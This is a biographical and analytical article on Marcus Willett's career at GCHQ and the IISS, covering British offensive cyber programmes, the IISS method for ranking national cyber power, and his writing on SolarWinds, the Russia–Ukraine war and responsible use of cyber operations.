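# Marcus Willett: career at GCHQ and the IISS, and main publications

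## Posts at GCHQ, 1985 to 2018

Marcus Willett is a former British intelligence official who spent 33 years at Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) and rose to be its deputy head. GCHQ intercepts and analyses communications for the British government, which is known as signals intelligence. It also leads the country's cyber security, and since 2016 has done so through its public-facing branch, the National Cyber Security Centre. Anne Keast-Butler became the agency's seventeenth head, or Director, in 2023, according to Merton College, Oxford's *Ms Anne Keast-Butler*. She still held the post in December 2026, when Martin (2026) quoted her in *GCHQ appoints Paul Chichester as first Tech Fellow*.

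Espionage through computer networks collects information from a target, ideally without disrupting the target's systems. Defence protects one's own systems. Offensive cyber operations disrupt, degrade or damage the target. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the agencies, made a similar distinction for all their work in its report for 2016–17. It defined "coverage" as the collection of information and "effects" as activities with outcomes in the real world. Its example of offensive cyber was Stuxnet, the 2009 attack that reprogrammed the controls of Iranian uranium centrifuges and physically damaged them. In practice, espionage and offensive cyber overlap because an attacker usually has to get into a system and study it before disrupting or damaging it. The committee counted interception and network access as parts of offensive work.

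Willett joined GCHQ in 1985 and was its first Director Cyber from 2008 to 2011. He also led the national programme for offensive cyber, held senior posts elsewhere in the intelligence community and became GCHQ's deputy head, but the dates of these posts are not public. In 2018 he left for the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research institute on defence and security, where he is Senior Adviser for Cyber.

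### Director Cyber and the 2009 strategy

The dates up to 2011 come from a single short biography, *Marcus Willett*, published by Cnam, a French public institution of higher education. It seems to have been written soon after he moved to the IISS, since it describes his "initial focus" there. He joined GCHQ in 1985 and served for 33 years, which is consistent with his leaving in 2018. None of his published biographies covers the 23 years before he became Director Cyber, so his early postings and grades remain unknown.

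The title of Director Cyber was new in 2008, and there is no public description of its duties at that time. A later holder, Sally Walker, had joint responsibility for the national offensive programme and led many aspects of the British partnership with US Cyber Command, the American military's cyber organisation, according to Defence IQ's *Sally Walker*. Her duties are a poor guide to Willett's because the programme did not yet exist when he held the post.

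As Director Cyber, Willett helped design the UK's first national cyber security strategy, according to Cnam. The government launched it in 2009, a year after its first National Security Strategy had given cyber defence a prominent place. In its annual report for 2008–09, the Intelligence and Security Committee also raised concerns about electronic attack on government, critical infrastructure and commercial companies, and recommended giving cyber security a higher priority.

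Sources differ on the date of Britain's first cyber strategy. *The National Cyber Force that Britain Needs?* (Devanny, Dwyer and colleagues, 2021), an academic report on British offensive cyber, lists only the 2011 and 2016 strategies before 2021, which would make the 2011 document the first. The parliamentary committee dates the first to 2009, as does IISS's *Cyber Capabilities and National Power*, which treats the 2011 and 2016 documents as updates. The 2009 date falls well within Willett's term.

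The early strategies dealt mainly with security and defence, though according to the IISS study they contain "clear allusions" to developing offensive capabilities. No public source indicates which parts Willett worked on. The phrase "helped design" is modest and allows for a contribution by Robert Hannigan, the other official with a claim to credit for the document.

### The National Offensive Cyber Programme

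According to Cnam, Willett "established and led a major UK national cyber programme" after his time as Director Cyber. Cnam doesn't name the programme, but King's College London, announcing a talk on his book, said he led "the UK national offensive cyber programme". This is almost certainly the National Offensive Cyber Programme (NOCP), which started in 2014 and so fits the timing. The other candidate is the National Cyber Security Programme, the government's fund for defensive work, but it was already about twenty months old in July 2012 and so began before Willett finished as Director Cyber.

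Philip Hammond, then Defence Secretary, announced in September 2013 that Britain would develop an offensive cyber capability. The Ministry of Defence and GCHQ set up the NOCP as a partnership in 2014, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Russia* (2021). The IISS study dates British development and use of such capabilities to the early 2000s at the latest. The NOCP changed the scale and organisation of this work, and GCHQ told the committee that the programme was a step change in the country's effort.

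In 2015 the Chancellor of the Exchequer described the programme's purpose as "a dedicated ability to counter-attack in cyberspace". GCHQ described it more broadly in evidence to the Intelligence and Security Committee, saying the programme would supply everything from tactical tools to high-end capabilities against other states. The high-end capabilities might never be used and would serve as deterrents. The plan ran for seven years in three tranches. By January 2017 GCHQ had just finished the first tranche and reported almost double the number of capabilities it had aimed for. But the committee blanked out the target in the published text, and a count is a weak measure of what Britain could do because offensive tools are usually specific to one system.

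GCHQ had longer experience of computer network operations than the Ministry of Defence, but it had built its skills to collect information, and Devanny and colleagues judge that producing effects was always its secondary mission. The ministry, whose job is to defend the country, by force where necessary, wanted cyber capabilities it could combine with its other weapons. The Defence Secretary had overall responsibility for the NOCP. GCHQ and the ministry had separate authorisations for operations, and the Chief of Defence Intelligence assured the Intelligence and Security Committee that joint teams could move "seamlessly" from one to the other. The committee had questioned whether the lines of accountability were clear, and asked for updates on how the dual process was working. Its concern had some basis, as Devanny and colleagues cite an account of a "long and difficult battle" between GCHQ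 and the ministry over authority for specific operations.

GCHQ was one of two organisations behind the programme, and the minister responsible for it was in the Ministry of Defence. Willett's biographies don't specify whether he "led" the whole programme or only GCHQ's share, and they give no start or end date. They don't link him to any particular operation, although the programme was active while he was at GCHQ. In 2017 the Defence Secretary announced that Britain was "using offensive cyber routinely" against Daesh, the Islamic State group, in Iraq and Syria.

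In September 2018 the government pledged £250 million for a larger successor to the NOCP, the National Cyber Force (NCF), with plans to grow from 500 people to 2,000. The NCF's *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023) says the force was created in 2020 and built on the NOCP. Devanny and colleagues write that the Prime Minister announced on 19 November 2020 that the force was operational, while the IISS study dates its public avowal to December.

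The main change was that the NCF put people from GCHQ, the Ministry of Defence and the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), together with the ministry's science laboratory, under a single commander. That commander reports both to the head of GCHQ and to the head of the armed forces' Strategic Command. Either the Foreign Secretary or the Defence Secretary authorises an operation, depending on the mission, so control at the top is still partly divided.

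Willett had left government two years before the National Cyber Force began. Its first commander was James Babbage, a GCHQ officer of nearly thirty years' service. The government first named him publicly in April 2023, in *National Cyber Force reveals how daily cyber operations protect the UK*. Willett has since written about the British arrangement in a chapter on "The UK model" in his book *Cyber Operations and Their Responsible Use* (2025).

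The National Cyber Force's third commander took over in September 2026, but the commander's name was not yet public when Martin (2026) reported the change in *UK appoints new commander of National Cyber Force*. In November the King opened the force's permanent headquarters at Samlesbury in Lancashire, and the general in charge of Britain's Cyber and Specialist Operations Command confirmed that the force was conducting offensive operations (Newsweek, *The secret cyber attack war is coming into the open*, 2026).

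### Posts elsewhere and the deputy headship

According to King's College London, Willett also held senior posts "across the wider UK intelligence and security community". The phrase would cover MI5, MI6, the Ministry of Defence's intelligence staff and the Cabinet Office bodies that coordinate them. No published biography specifies which of these he worked for, in what job or when.

According to the Cnam biography, Willett also contributed to the design and implementation of UK defence and security strategy "as a senior member of the national security community", and managed relations with foreign security partners. The biography gives no title for this work. He may have held a post with "strategy" in its name, but no document shows that he did.

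The deputy headship is better documented, though still thinly. The Cnam text does not mention it, but describes him as "leading GCHQ intelligence efforts across the whole breadth" of national priorities, which would suit a deputy head in charge of operations. Jacob (2019) gives him the title in *Marcus Willett CB OBE joins Reliance acsn Ltd. Advisory Board*, a February 2019 notice of his appointment as an adviser to a London cyber security company. The company's fuller announcement, published in Vigilance Security Magazine as *Marcus Willett CB OBE joins Reliance acsn Ltd Advisory Board*, has the same career summary. Devanny and Dwyer (2021) also introduced him as a former deputy head in *What does Britain's new Cyber Force mean for the future*, a notice of a panel discussion.

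According to the fullest account, from King's College London, Willett as deputy head had "personal responsibility for, amongst other things, all GCHQ cyber operations". The publisher's biography for his book contains the same sentence, so it is not independent evidence. The term "cyber operations" usually covers both spying through networks and acting against a target, which would make this a very large responsibility. It is less clear whether he was also responsible for defence. The National Cyber Security Centre was part of GCHQ but had its own chief executive, Ciaran Martin, and none of the biographies places the centre under Willett.

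### Overlap with Conrad Prince and Robert Hannigan

Two other former GCHQ officials have public biographies that read in places much like Willett's, and it is easy to confuse the three.

Conrad Prince was Director General for Operations and Deputy Director of GCHQ from 2008 to 2015, according to the author's note to an article by Prince and Fishwick for the Cipher Brief, an American security publication. *Conrad Prince CB*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, adds that he led the agency's intelligence and cyber operations for seven years and oversaw the development of the national offensive cyber capability. After 2015 he became the government's Cyber Security Ambassador, helping other countries build up their defences.

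Prince and Willett were both deputy head, and both had charge of GCHQ's cyber operations. If GCHQ had only one deputy head at a time and Willett came second, he would have held the post for about three years at most, because Prince's seven years ended in 2015 and Willett left in 2018. No source states that Willett took over directly from Prince.

Prince and Willett probably both worked on offensive cyber for a while. Prince was responsible for developing the capability from 2008 to 2015, which includes the first year or so of the NOCP. A director general can oversee the development of a capability while someone else leads the programme that pays for much of it. Willett's whole term as Director Cyber also fell within Prince's time in charge of operations. Their titles suggest that Willett was junior to Prince in those years, though the reporting line is not public.

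Robert Hannigan and Willett are both linked to the 2009 strategy and the NOCP. The *About* page on Hannigan's personal website credits him with having "drawn up" the first Cyber Security Strategy, and London Speaker Bureau Asia describes him as responsible for it. He was the Prime Minister's Security Adviser from 2007 to 2010 and worked in the Cabinet Office, while Willett was at GCHQ. Hannigan was probably in charge of the document, with Willett contributing as GCHQ's senior cyber official. This is roughly what the wording of their biographies suggests, but who drafted what is not on record.

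Hannigan was then Director of GCHQ from 2014 to 2017, a period that included the first years of the NOCP. RUSI's *Robert Hannigan CMG* describes him as responsible for the national offensive cyber programme "with military colleagues". Here too the dates allow both claims, since the head of an agency answers for a programme that a subordinate runs. Walker's "joint responsibility" for the NOCP is a third such claim. She probably held it later, because her career ended with designing the NCF.

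Hannigan's and Walker's biographies both describe responsibility for the programme as shared. The short notes on Willett do not, but the programme was a partnership throughout, so any statement that he led it should be qualified in the same way.

### Honours

Willett is a Companion of the Order of the Bath (CB), an honour that goes mainly to senior civil servants and military officers. The Gazette's notice of 30 December 2017, *Order of the Bath*, names "Marcus Boyd WILLETT O.B.E." in the Diplomatic Service and Overseas List as "Director General, Foreign and Commonwealth Office", honoured "For services to national security".

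The notice does not mention GCHQ, and neither it nor Willett's biographies explain the Foreign Office title. Director General is a civil service grade, normally one below the permanent secretary who runs a department, and is not the same as the post of Director of GCHQ. Willett's grade is consistent with his being deputy head by the end of 2017, since Prince had held the same grade as deputy, but it does not prove that he was.

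The letters after his name in the notice show that he was already an Officer of the Order of the British Empire (OBE). The notice does not date that award, and his biographies give neither the year nor the reason.

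## Work at the IISS since 2018 and the measurement of cyber power

### The post of Senior Adviser

Willett became Senior Adviser for Cyber at the IISS in 2018, and his first task was to find a way to measure states' cyber power. According to Cnam, he "helps to develop and deliver" a research programme called Cyber, Space and Future Conflict, which covers how states use cyber and similar technologies to gain power and how these may be used in future wars. This wording suggests that he contributed to the programme but did not lead it.

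Willett's post as senior adviser looks similar to that of Nigel Inkster, an earlier specialist at the institute, since both men combined the role with outside work. Inkster worked full-time for the IISS from 2007 to 2016 and finished as Director for Cybersecurity and Future Conflict. He then became a senior adviser and also worked for an economics consultancy, according to AbeBooks' *Nigel Inkster*. The programme also had a senior fellow, Greg Austin, and a research fellow, Franz-Stefan Gady, who together presented its main study in the IISS podcast *Measuring state cyber power* (2021).

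There is stronger evidence that Willett led the measurement project than that he led the programme. In an interview that Strategic Study India (2020) reposted from the blog Strife, Austin said the project began before he joined the institute and that "a couple of very experienced professionals", whom he didn't name, had run it. Willett was very probably one of the two, because the method was his initial focus at the IISS and he spoke at the project's public event on 29 January 2020.

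The publisher's biography for Willett's book, which has a 2025 copyright date, still describes him as Senior Adviser, as does King's College London's note for a talk on the book. 2025 is therefore the latest year for which a source confirms him in the post.

### From the *Survival* article to a method

Willett's "Assessing Cyber Power" appeared in the IISS journal *Survival* in early 2019 (vol. 61, no. 1, pp. 85–90). Inkster's "Measuring Military Cyber Power" dates from 2017, so the institute was interested in the problem before Willett arrived.

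Willett's six-page article was probably more of an announcement than a finished method. According to Journals of India's *Report on cyber capability by International Institute for Strategic Studies* (2021), the institute announced in a February 2019 *Survival* article that it intended to develop a way of assessing states' cyber capabilities and their contribution to national power. The date and subject match Willett's article. The method, meant to help governments see which capabilities make the most difference to national power, came out with the first full study in 2021.

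The researchers start by gathering evidence on a state from government documents, other open sources and interviews with experts, according to the South China Morning Post's *US remains the world's dominant power in cyberspace*. They then assess the state in seven categories:

- Strategy and doctrine: the state's aims in cyberspace, the money behind them and its military thinking.
- Governance, command and control: who sets policy and who commands operations.
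- Core cyber-intelligence capability: how well the state collects information through networks, identifies attackers and uses what it learns.
- Cyber empowerment and dependence: what the economy, society and armed forces gain from digital technology, and how exposed they are because they rely on it.
- Cyber security and resilience: how well government, companies and citizens withstand attacks and recover from them.
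- Global leadership in cyberspace affairs: the state's influence on international rules, and its alliances.
- Offensive cyber capability: its means of attacking others through networks, and its record of using them.

The researchers also consider how all this affects international security, economic competition and military affairs, and then place the state in one of three tiers.

| Tier | Test | States in the 2021 study |
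|---|---|---|
| One | World-leading strengths in all the categories | United States |
| Two | World-leading strengths in some categories | Australia, Canada, China, France, Israel, Russia, United Kingdom |
| Three | Strengths or potential strengths in some categories, significant weaknesses in others | India, Indonesia, Iran, Japan, Malaysia, North Korea, Vietnam |

A state must be world-leading in every category to enter the top tier. The second tier is very wide, and the institute lists the states in it alphabetically, without ranking them.

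The tests for the second and third tiers also overlap, because a state can have world-leading strengths in some categories and serious weaknesses in others. The definitions alone therefore don't determine which tier China or Japan belongs in. China is in the second tier despite weak defences. Japan has a world-class high-tech industry but is in the third tier because its cyber security is limited and its constitution prevents it from developing offensive capabilities, as the South China Morning Post reports. The institute considered Japan well placed to move up.

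The method is mainly qualitative, partly because states keep much of the relevant evidence secret. Scores also depend heavily on what the researcher decides to count, and the IISS chapter on the UK includes an example from artificial intelligence research. In a 2020 ranking of institutions by their contributions to the field's two leading conferences, Oxford came seventh, Cambridge 22nd and University College London 30th, which put the UK about level with China. But a count of publications on artificial intelligence in health left the UK outside the top 20 countries. The IISS cautions in a footnote that the conference ranking has weaknesses, "as do all rudimentary scoring systems".

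### The 2021 net assessment

The IISS began its study in February 2019, according to Breaking Defense's *US 'Retains Clear Superiority' In Cyber; China Rising* (2021). By January 2020 the team had completed thirteen country studies, and Austin was already describing American cyber power as "miles ahead" of any other country's. The institute published the results on 28 June 2021 as *Cyber Capabilities and National Power: A Net Assessment*. A net assessment weighs each state's strengths against its weaknesses and compares it with the other states.

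The IISS study covers 15 states and groups them from a Western point of view. Four are members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the United States, the UK, Canada and Australia. The study leaves out the fifth member, New Zealand. It includes France, Israel and Japan as capable allies; China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as threats; and India, Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam as states at an earlier stage of developing cyber power.

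The United States owed its place at the top to its digital industry, its skill in cryptography and its ability to carry out "sophisticated, surgical" cyber strikes, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China's cyber power at least 10 years behind the US* (2021). It also had strong allies. The researchers expected American digital-industrial superiority to last at least ten years because the United States was still ahead of China in advanced technology and its economic and military use, and because since 2018 it and several allies had restricted China's access to some Western technologies.

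China's record on offence and espionage was not what kept it in the second tier. In the scale of their operations, their experience and their reach, China and Russia "probably surpass all other states except the US", according to a passage of the study that Verdict quotes. China also had the world's most extensive system of domestic surveillance and censorship. Its weaknesses lay elsewhere:

- Its core defences were weak compared with those of the United States, and its policies for protecting critical infrastructure were at an early stage. The government's concern with controlling content on the internet may have distracted it from securing the networks.
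- Its analysis of cyber intelligence was "less mature" than that of the Five Eyes, because ideology and the political goals of Communist Party leaders shaped it.
- It still depended on foreign companies for core internet technology.

To join the United States in the top tier, China would need closer links between universities, industry and government, and much better teaching of cyber skills. It would also have to show that it could work in alliance with other capable states. The researchers still considered China the state best placed to join the top tier because of its growing digital industry.

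A team produced the study, and one catalogue credits the IISS volume only to "Various Authors". Austin presented the findings to the press. Eight months earlier, he had argued the case about China's defences under his own name in *The Strategic Implications of China's Weak Cyber Defences* (Austin, 2020), published in *Survival*. Willett's part is less visible. The introduction to Pentest's interview with him, *Acting responsibly in Cyber Space* (2021), lists both the methodology and the net assessment among his recent publications, while his publisher's biography mentions only the methodology. These sources support calling him an originator of the method and a contributor to the assessment, but not its lead author.

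### The United Kingdom as an example

The UK chapter shows how the seven judgements combine. The IISS researchers found clear political direction under strategy and doctrine. They took the government's doubling of its investment to £1.9 billion for 2016–21, during a period of austerity, as a sign of priority. On governance, they considered the National Cyber Force's single command unique in the world.

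Intelligence was a world-class British strength. The evidence included the country's record of detecting and disrupting hostile activity, and the documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, which gave many hints of GCHQ's reach. Cyber security was another strength. The UK came first of 175 countries in a 2018 index from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, and its share of the world's phishing attacks fell from 5.3% to 2.2% between 2016 and 2018. The UK was also active internationally. It had helped more than 80 countries improve their security, and in 2019 it worked with the Netherlands to get the European Union to adopt sanctions against hackers. Leaving the EU threatened to weaken that influence.

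The assessment of Britain was mixed on empowerment and dependence. The digital economy made up just over 55% of British GDP in 2018, second only to the United States at 59%. But the country relied on foreign manufacturers for much of its telecommunications equipment, and lacked the industry to build and export the technology that may shape the future internet. A government inquiry in 2020 found shortages of cyber expertise at every level, from basic skills to specialists. Britain also could not invest on the scale of the United States or China.

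The researchers called the evidence on offensive capability "understandably scant" but concluded that it seemed to support the government's claim to be a world leader alongside the United States.

The chapter has no scores, so the reader must infer which shortfall decided the tier. The industrial base is the most likely, followed by the skills shortage and limited money. That would fit the finding, reported by Verdict, that domestic technology companies able to develop cyber expertise matter most to a country's overall capability.

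This favourable account covers an agency that Willett had helped to run until three years earlier. His experience was valuable to the project, but it also gave him an interest in how GCHQ was assessed. The chapter cites public sources for most of its claims, so readers can check them. But it relies on unnamed "specialists with deep experience" of British capabilities for the view that the armed forces need full careers in cyber.

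### China's place in the Harvard index

Nine months before the IISS study, a group at Harvard's Belfer Center published a numerical ranking, *National Cyber Power Index 2020* (Voo, Hemani and colleagues, 2020), which put the United States first, China second and the UK third. According to the summary that the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced in *Ranking National Cyber Power*, the group measured 30 countries against seven national objectives, using 32 indicators of intent and 27 of capability, all from public data.

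Second place and second tier are closer than they sound, because a numbered list has to put some country second, however far it is behind the first. The IISS tiers show that gap, but not any order among the seven states below it. Both groups put the United States first, and the IISS also saw China as the most likely challenger.

The remaining difference comes mostly from the criteria each method uses. The Harvard index counts a state's intent as well as its capability, so ambition can raise its position. The IISS requires strength in every category for its top tier, so weak defences are enough to keep a state out. A numerical index does not necessarily rank China highly. As Austin pointed out, China came 27th in the International Telecommunication Union's index, which covers cyber security.

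The Harvard group and the IISS disagreed more clearly about Japan. The Harvard group ranked it ninth, ahead of Australia and Israel, while the IISS put it a tier below both.

### Objections to the tiers

Emilio Iasiello, a cyber intelligence analyst, called any attempt to assess cyber power "purely a subjective exercise" in OODA Loop's *Don't Rely on Tiered Rankings to Measure Cyber Power*. He criticised the IISS for not stating its assumptions or explaining which kinds of evidence it relied on most. A published strategy, for example, does not make a country harder to attack. He also noted that the only top-tier state had suffered some of the most notable attacks, and that weaker states can buy the tools they need. He would measure a state's power by the damage its known operations have caused, though he accepted that these may reveal only part of what it can do.

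The institute does not claim precision, acknowledges where secrecy limits the evidence, and assesses seven categories so that a verdict does not depend on one doubtful measure. This is a reasonable defence against the charge of false exactness, but a weaker answer to the complaint about assumptions, since a reader still can't tell how much weakness in one category outweighs strength in another. Iasiello's alternative is also flawed, because it would favour states that attack often and get caught.

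Robert Hannigan, the former head of GCHQ, agreed with many of the findings but questioned the weight given to defence. He told reporters that Russia and China "need it less urgently than open western economies" because criminal groups that Russia tolerates attack the West and the reverse is not true (Free Malaysia Today). If he is right, weak defences should count less against China's position. But his argument is about crime and restraint in peacetime, and poorly defended networks would be a liability for either country in a war between states.

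Beecroft (2021) argued in *The West Should Not Be Complacent About China's Cyber Capabilities* that much Chinese espionage gathers data and access that may become useful only years later, so an assessment of cyber power at a single point in time is likely to miss the value of this espionage.

### The second volume

The IISS accepted the point about snapshots when it published a second volume in 2023. The new assessments "only represent a snapshot in time", according to the announcement in Asia Pacific Defence Reporter. The volume applied the same seven categories to Brazil, Estonia, Germany, the Netherlands, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, bringing the total to 25 states.

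None of the ten countries reached the top tier. Germany and the Netherlands were the strongest. Estonia and Singapore had exemplary cyber security, but the researchers did not regard them as world leaders because they had modest intelligence capabilities and lacked the necessary technology industry and personnel. The announcement names no authors, so it is not clear whether Willett took part.

The institute has since built the Cyber Power Matrix, an interactive platform that tracks what states do in cyberspace, according to Asian Voice's *Redefining state influence in cyberspace*. Continuous tracking would help keep the assessments up to date, but it would not make the judgements less subjective.

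### Advisory work outside the IISS

Willett took on commercial work soon after leaving government. Jacob reported that the London cyber security company Reliance acsn appointed him to its advisory board in February 2019, the month the measurement project began. The notice does not give his duties, pay or length of appointment.

According to his publisher's biography, Willett has also advised unnamed government policymakers and private companies in the UK, the United States and elsewhere. He has worked with the International Committee of the Red Cross too. In the Pentest interview of July 2021, he said that "we" had been discussing with the committee whether carefully controlled cyber operations could replace more destructive attacks in war. He did not make clear whether "we" meant the IISS or whether the work was paid.

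## Articles and book on how states use cyber operations

Willett's three publications since 2021 focus more on how states use cyber power than on how to measure it. They are two articles in *Survival*, the IISS's bimonthly journal of international affairs, and a book in the institute's Adelphi series on international security. He also gave several interviews in 2021 and 2022, one of which includes a detailed definition of responsible behaviour in cyberspace.

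### The SolarWinds article

Willett's "Lessons of the SolarWinds Hack" appeared in the IISS journal *Survival*, vol. 63, no. 2, April–May 2021. In the hack, Russian spies reached many organisations at once, including parts of the US government, through software they had bought from SolarWinds, an American company. Security specialists call this a supply-chain operation. Willett examined the "painful lessons" of the hack for the United States, according to the issue's contents page.

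His interview with Pentest three months later suggests what he thought those lessons were. He said that spies had always used suppliers to reach well-protected targets, and that an official in his old position would do the same if the target was legitimate, the operation had political and legal authorisation, and there was no other way in. He expected states to keep spying through supply chains, so he thought customers had to demand better security. They could start by asking a supplier whether it had had an outside security audit in the past year, and what the audit found.

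The article soon got a response in *Learning from SolarWinds* (Cooper, Marlowe and Preble, 2021), a podcast episode of 24 June 2021 from the American defence website War on the Rocks. The three hosts discussed whether SolarWinds was an attack or a hack, whether the difference matters, whether complete defence is feasible, and which international norms might limit the harm from hacking.

Willett returned to the same questions in July, arguing that the word "attack" mattered a great deal because "armed attack" has a meaning in international law, while technicians use "cyber-attack" for any assault on code or data. A government that confuses the two may respond too strongly. He said basic precautions stop about 90% of attacks, while accepting that people dispute the figure. He did not believe defence could be complete, so he thought companies should plan for some attacks getting through.

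The harder problem is how to respond to a state that has broken into a country's networks but done no damage. Malware installed for spying "can be easily turned into something else", and the victim may not know what the intruder intends. Willett listed the measures the United States had used: diplomatic protests coordinated with allies, economic sanctions and criminal charges. Charges rarely lead to a trial, but they stop the accused from travelling to countries that might extradite them. The United States could also respond with its own cyber operations. He thought force was a justified response to an operation that caused death, injury or serious damage.

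### The Ukraine article

"The Cyber Dimension of the Russia–Ukraine War" appeared in *Survival*, vol. 64, no. 5, October–November 2022. According to the summary in IISS's *Survival 64.5* (2022), Willett concluded that the war showed a lot about cyber warfare, including about "the battle for hearts and minds" and the role of "vigilantes". Vigilantes here are civilian hackers who join a war on their own initiative or at a government's invitation, as volunteers did in the IT Army of Ukraine. They complicate any theory of responsible cyber operations, because a government that encourages them has little control over what they attack.

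Shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine, Willett was interviewed for SecurityWeek's *Russia, Ukraine and the Danger of a Global Cyberwar* (2022). He said the great unknown was how far Russian hackers had already hidden themselves in Ukraine's critical infrastructure, especially the electricity grid, and that using such access to prepare for an invasion would be a classic use of cyber operations. He expected Russia to be "bending over backwards" to keep its malware from spreading to NATO countries, although Russian criminals might attack those countries with ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays.

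The forecast about how malware would spread looked roughly right in the first days of the war. SecurityWeek reported destructive malware at government contractors in Latvia and Lithuania, both NATO members, but its effects were very small compared with the worldwide damage from earlier Russian malware.

An undated Jerusalem Post article, *Ex-GCHQ cyber chief*, quotes Willett as saying, "I do not think wars can be lost in cyberspace alone." Russia's cyber operations in the Ukraine war achieved less than many analysts had expected, which gave him no obvious reason to change his mind. Scholars of the war have cited the *Survival* article, and Willett reused its title for a chapter of his book.

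### The Adelphi book

*Cyber Operations and Their Responsible Use* is Willett's longest work, at 360 pages. It makes up issues 511–513 of volume 64 of the Adelphi series, dated August–December 2024. It went on sale in November 2024, but Routledge gives it a 2025 copyright date, so some references date it 2024 and others 2025.

In the abstract accompanying the fifth chapter, *Strategic risks*, Willett (2024) begins by arguing that there is no coherent or widely shared understanding of what cyber operations are, what they can do or what using them responsibly would involve. He thinks this confusion leads policymakers and the people who oversee them to make poor decisions, and makes it harder for a liberal democracy to keep public consent for developing and using cyber capabilities.

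A former official can explain how cyber operations work in general, but readers have few British cases against which to check the explanation, partly because of official secrecy. MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues (2026) describe "an almost complete lack of primary evidence" on operations by the National Cyber Force and other British bodies in *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects*, a collection of essays from RUSI.

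After an introduction called "Attacking the issue", Willett arranges the book in eight chapters:

1. "What we mean" deals with terms.
2. "A short history of cyber operations" covers their use so far.
3. "The cyber dimension of the Russia–Ukraine war" returns to the subject of the 2022 article.
4. "The strategic utility of cyber operations" is about what states can gain from them.
5. "Strategic risks" is about the dangers.
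6. "Responsible cyber power" is about how states should use them.
7. "The UK model" covers the British arrangement.
8. "The future" looks ahead.

Willett covers definitions, history, Ukraine and the uses of cyber operations before he turns to their risks in a chapter that starts on page 171, almost halfway through the book. The conclusion is called "Maintaining balance".

In 2021 Willett called miscalculation the biggest risk in cyber operations between states. In his example, a state interferes mildly with another country's water supply to show what it can do, but the malware malfunctions, the water becomes poisonous and people die. The first state meant to stay below the threshold of war, but the second may believe it has been crossed.

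### What Willett means by responsible use

Britain and the United States had promised to use their cyber power responsibly, but "without giving many indications as to what precisely this means", as Willett told SecurityWeek in 2022. He had already suggested a meaning in the Pentest interview of July 2021, and it has five parts:

- **Careful targeting.** The operation should affect only its intended target, as far as possible.
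- **Command and control.** The people running the operation should be able to direct it and stop it, for example with a "kill switch" that turns the malware off.
- **A short list of forbidden targets.** Willett named hospitals, emergency services and nuclear command and control.
- **Action against criminals.** A state should deal with hackers known to be operating from its territory.
- **Limits on proliferation.** A state should keep advanced tools away from governments and groups that would misuse them.

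All five conditions come from the interview. The book has a chapter on responsible cyber power, but neither the chapter's title nor the book's abstract lists any conditions, so it is unclear from these whether Willett kept the same five. He was tentative about proliferation even in 2021. It came up only at the end of the interview, when the interviewer asked about Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Willett said Israel should perhaps have prevented its spread, and that "we should perhaps add this" to the definition.

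Willett deliberately kept the list of forbidden targets short. When the interviewer asked about reports that President Biden had told President Putin that critical national infrastructure should be off-limits, he thought a ban that broad was unrealistic, because all states would consider some infrastructure a fair target in war and would have to study it and gain access to it in peacetime. They would also argue over what counted as critical. He preferred to protect a few targets that nobody could justify attacking, and to concentrate on making the rest more resilient.

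This makes his definition more permissive than the word "responsible" suggests. If it was careful, a state could meet the definition while hiding malware in a rival's power grid during peacetime. But the malware could cause the kind of miscalculation he feared, since the rival would have to guess whether it was there for spying or sabotage.

WannaCry, the North Korean ransomware that hit Britain's National Health Service in 2017, shows why a list of forbidden targets is not enough. It infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, according to Pentest. Willett said the North Koreans had lost control of the malware and had not set out to harm hospitals. If so, a promise not to attack hospitals would not have protected them, but proper control of the operation might have.

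Willett thought action against criminals was a good place for governments to start, because every state suffers from cybercrime. He wanted them to agree on what should happen once a state has indisputable evidence that a gang is working from its territory. He thought attacking the gangs through cyberspace achieves little, because they shut down, change their name and start again. However, his proposal needs the cooperation of governments that now ignore the gangs, and he did not explain how to get it. Willett pointed out that if Biden threatened to act against Russian gangs himself and Putin called his bluff, the United States would have to carry out the threat.

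Intelligence agencies use flaws in software to get into systems, but an agency that keeps a flaw secret leaves everyone who uses the software exposed. Willett said that British and American agencies disclose flaws by default, and that they had handed over thousands and kept very few. Both countries have published their process for deciding which flaws to disclose, but outsiders can't easily check what share the agencies keep.

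### Stuxnet and NotPetya

Willett uses the malware Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, as his example of a responsible cyber operation, and NotPetya as his example of an irresponsible one. In June 2017 Russian hackers hijacked the updates of MEDoc, a Ukrainian accounting program, to send out NotPetya, which destroyed data and then spread around the world by itself.

Willett acknowledged to SecurityWeek that Stuxnet, like NotPetya, spread beyond its target, but said it could do damage only where it found the specific software that made the centrifuges spin, "with lots of other conditions". NotPetya affected the operating system of any computer it landed on. He had made the same point in 2021, adding that Stuxnet had kill switches and that its operators kept it under control.

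This is a good reply on the question of damage, since malware that infects a computer and does nothing is much less harmful than malware that wipes it. But the spread still mattered, because owners of infected machines had to find and remove the malware, and anyone who came across a copy could study it. Willett's own condition about proliferation covers the second problem, but he added it after the interview in which he praised Stuxnet.

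The comparison also tests only part of his definition, because it shows the value of targeting and control but has little to do with criminals or forbidden targets. It does not settle whether an operation is lawful either, since a very precise operation can still be illegal. Willett said in 2021 that serious damage to another state's critical infrastructure would be a use of force, and Stuxnet physically damaged equipment at a nuclear site. The United States has never admitted to developing Stuxnet, so there is no official legal case to examine.

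Willett's main argument for Stuxnet was that it had replaced a more warlike solution and left time for diplomacy. He argued similarly that in war, using a cyber operation to interrupt an air defence unit's communications, then restoring them afterwards, would kill fewer people and leave less to rebuild than destroying them with missiles. He admitted that commanders would need to know the operation would work and what else it might damage, and that this was difficult.

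The Tällberg Foundation's *Cyber (In)Security in a Connected World*, the notice for an August 2021 podcast interview, lists the International Committee of the Red Cross among the bodies Willett advised. At least some of his discussions with the committee were therefore probably his own work and not the IISS's.

### International law

In the Pentest interview Willett was less sure than before that existing international law was enough. He had previously argued, as liberal democracies generally do, that states only need to apply it correctly. By July 2021 he was "starting to believe" that governments might have to think differently, because recent operations had made some laws "look a little tired". He suggested that liberal democracies might take the lead on new law instead of leaving it to Russia and China.

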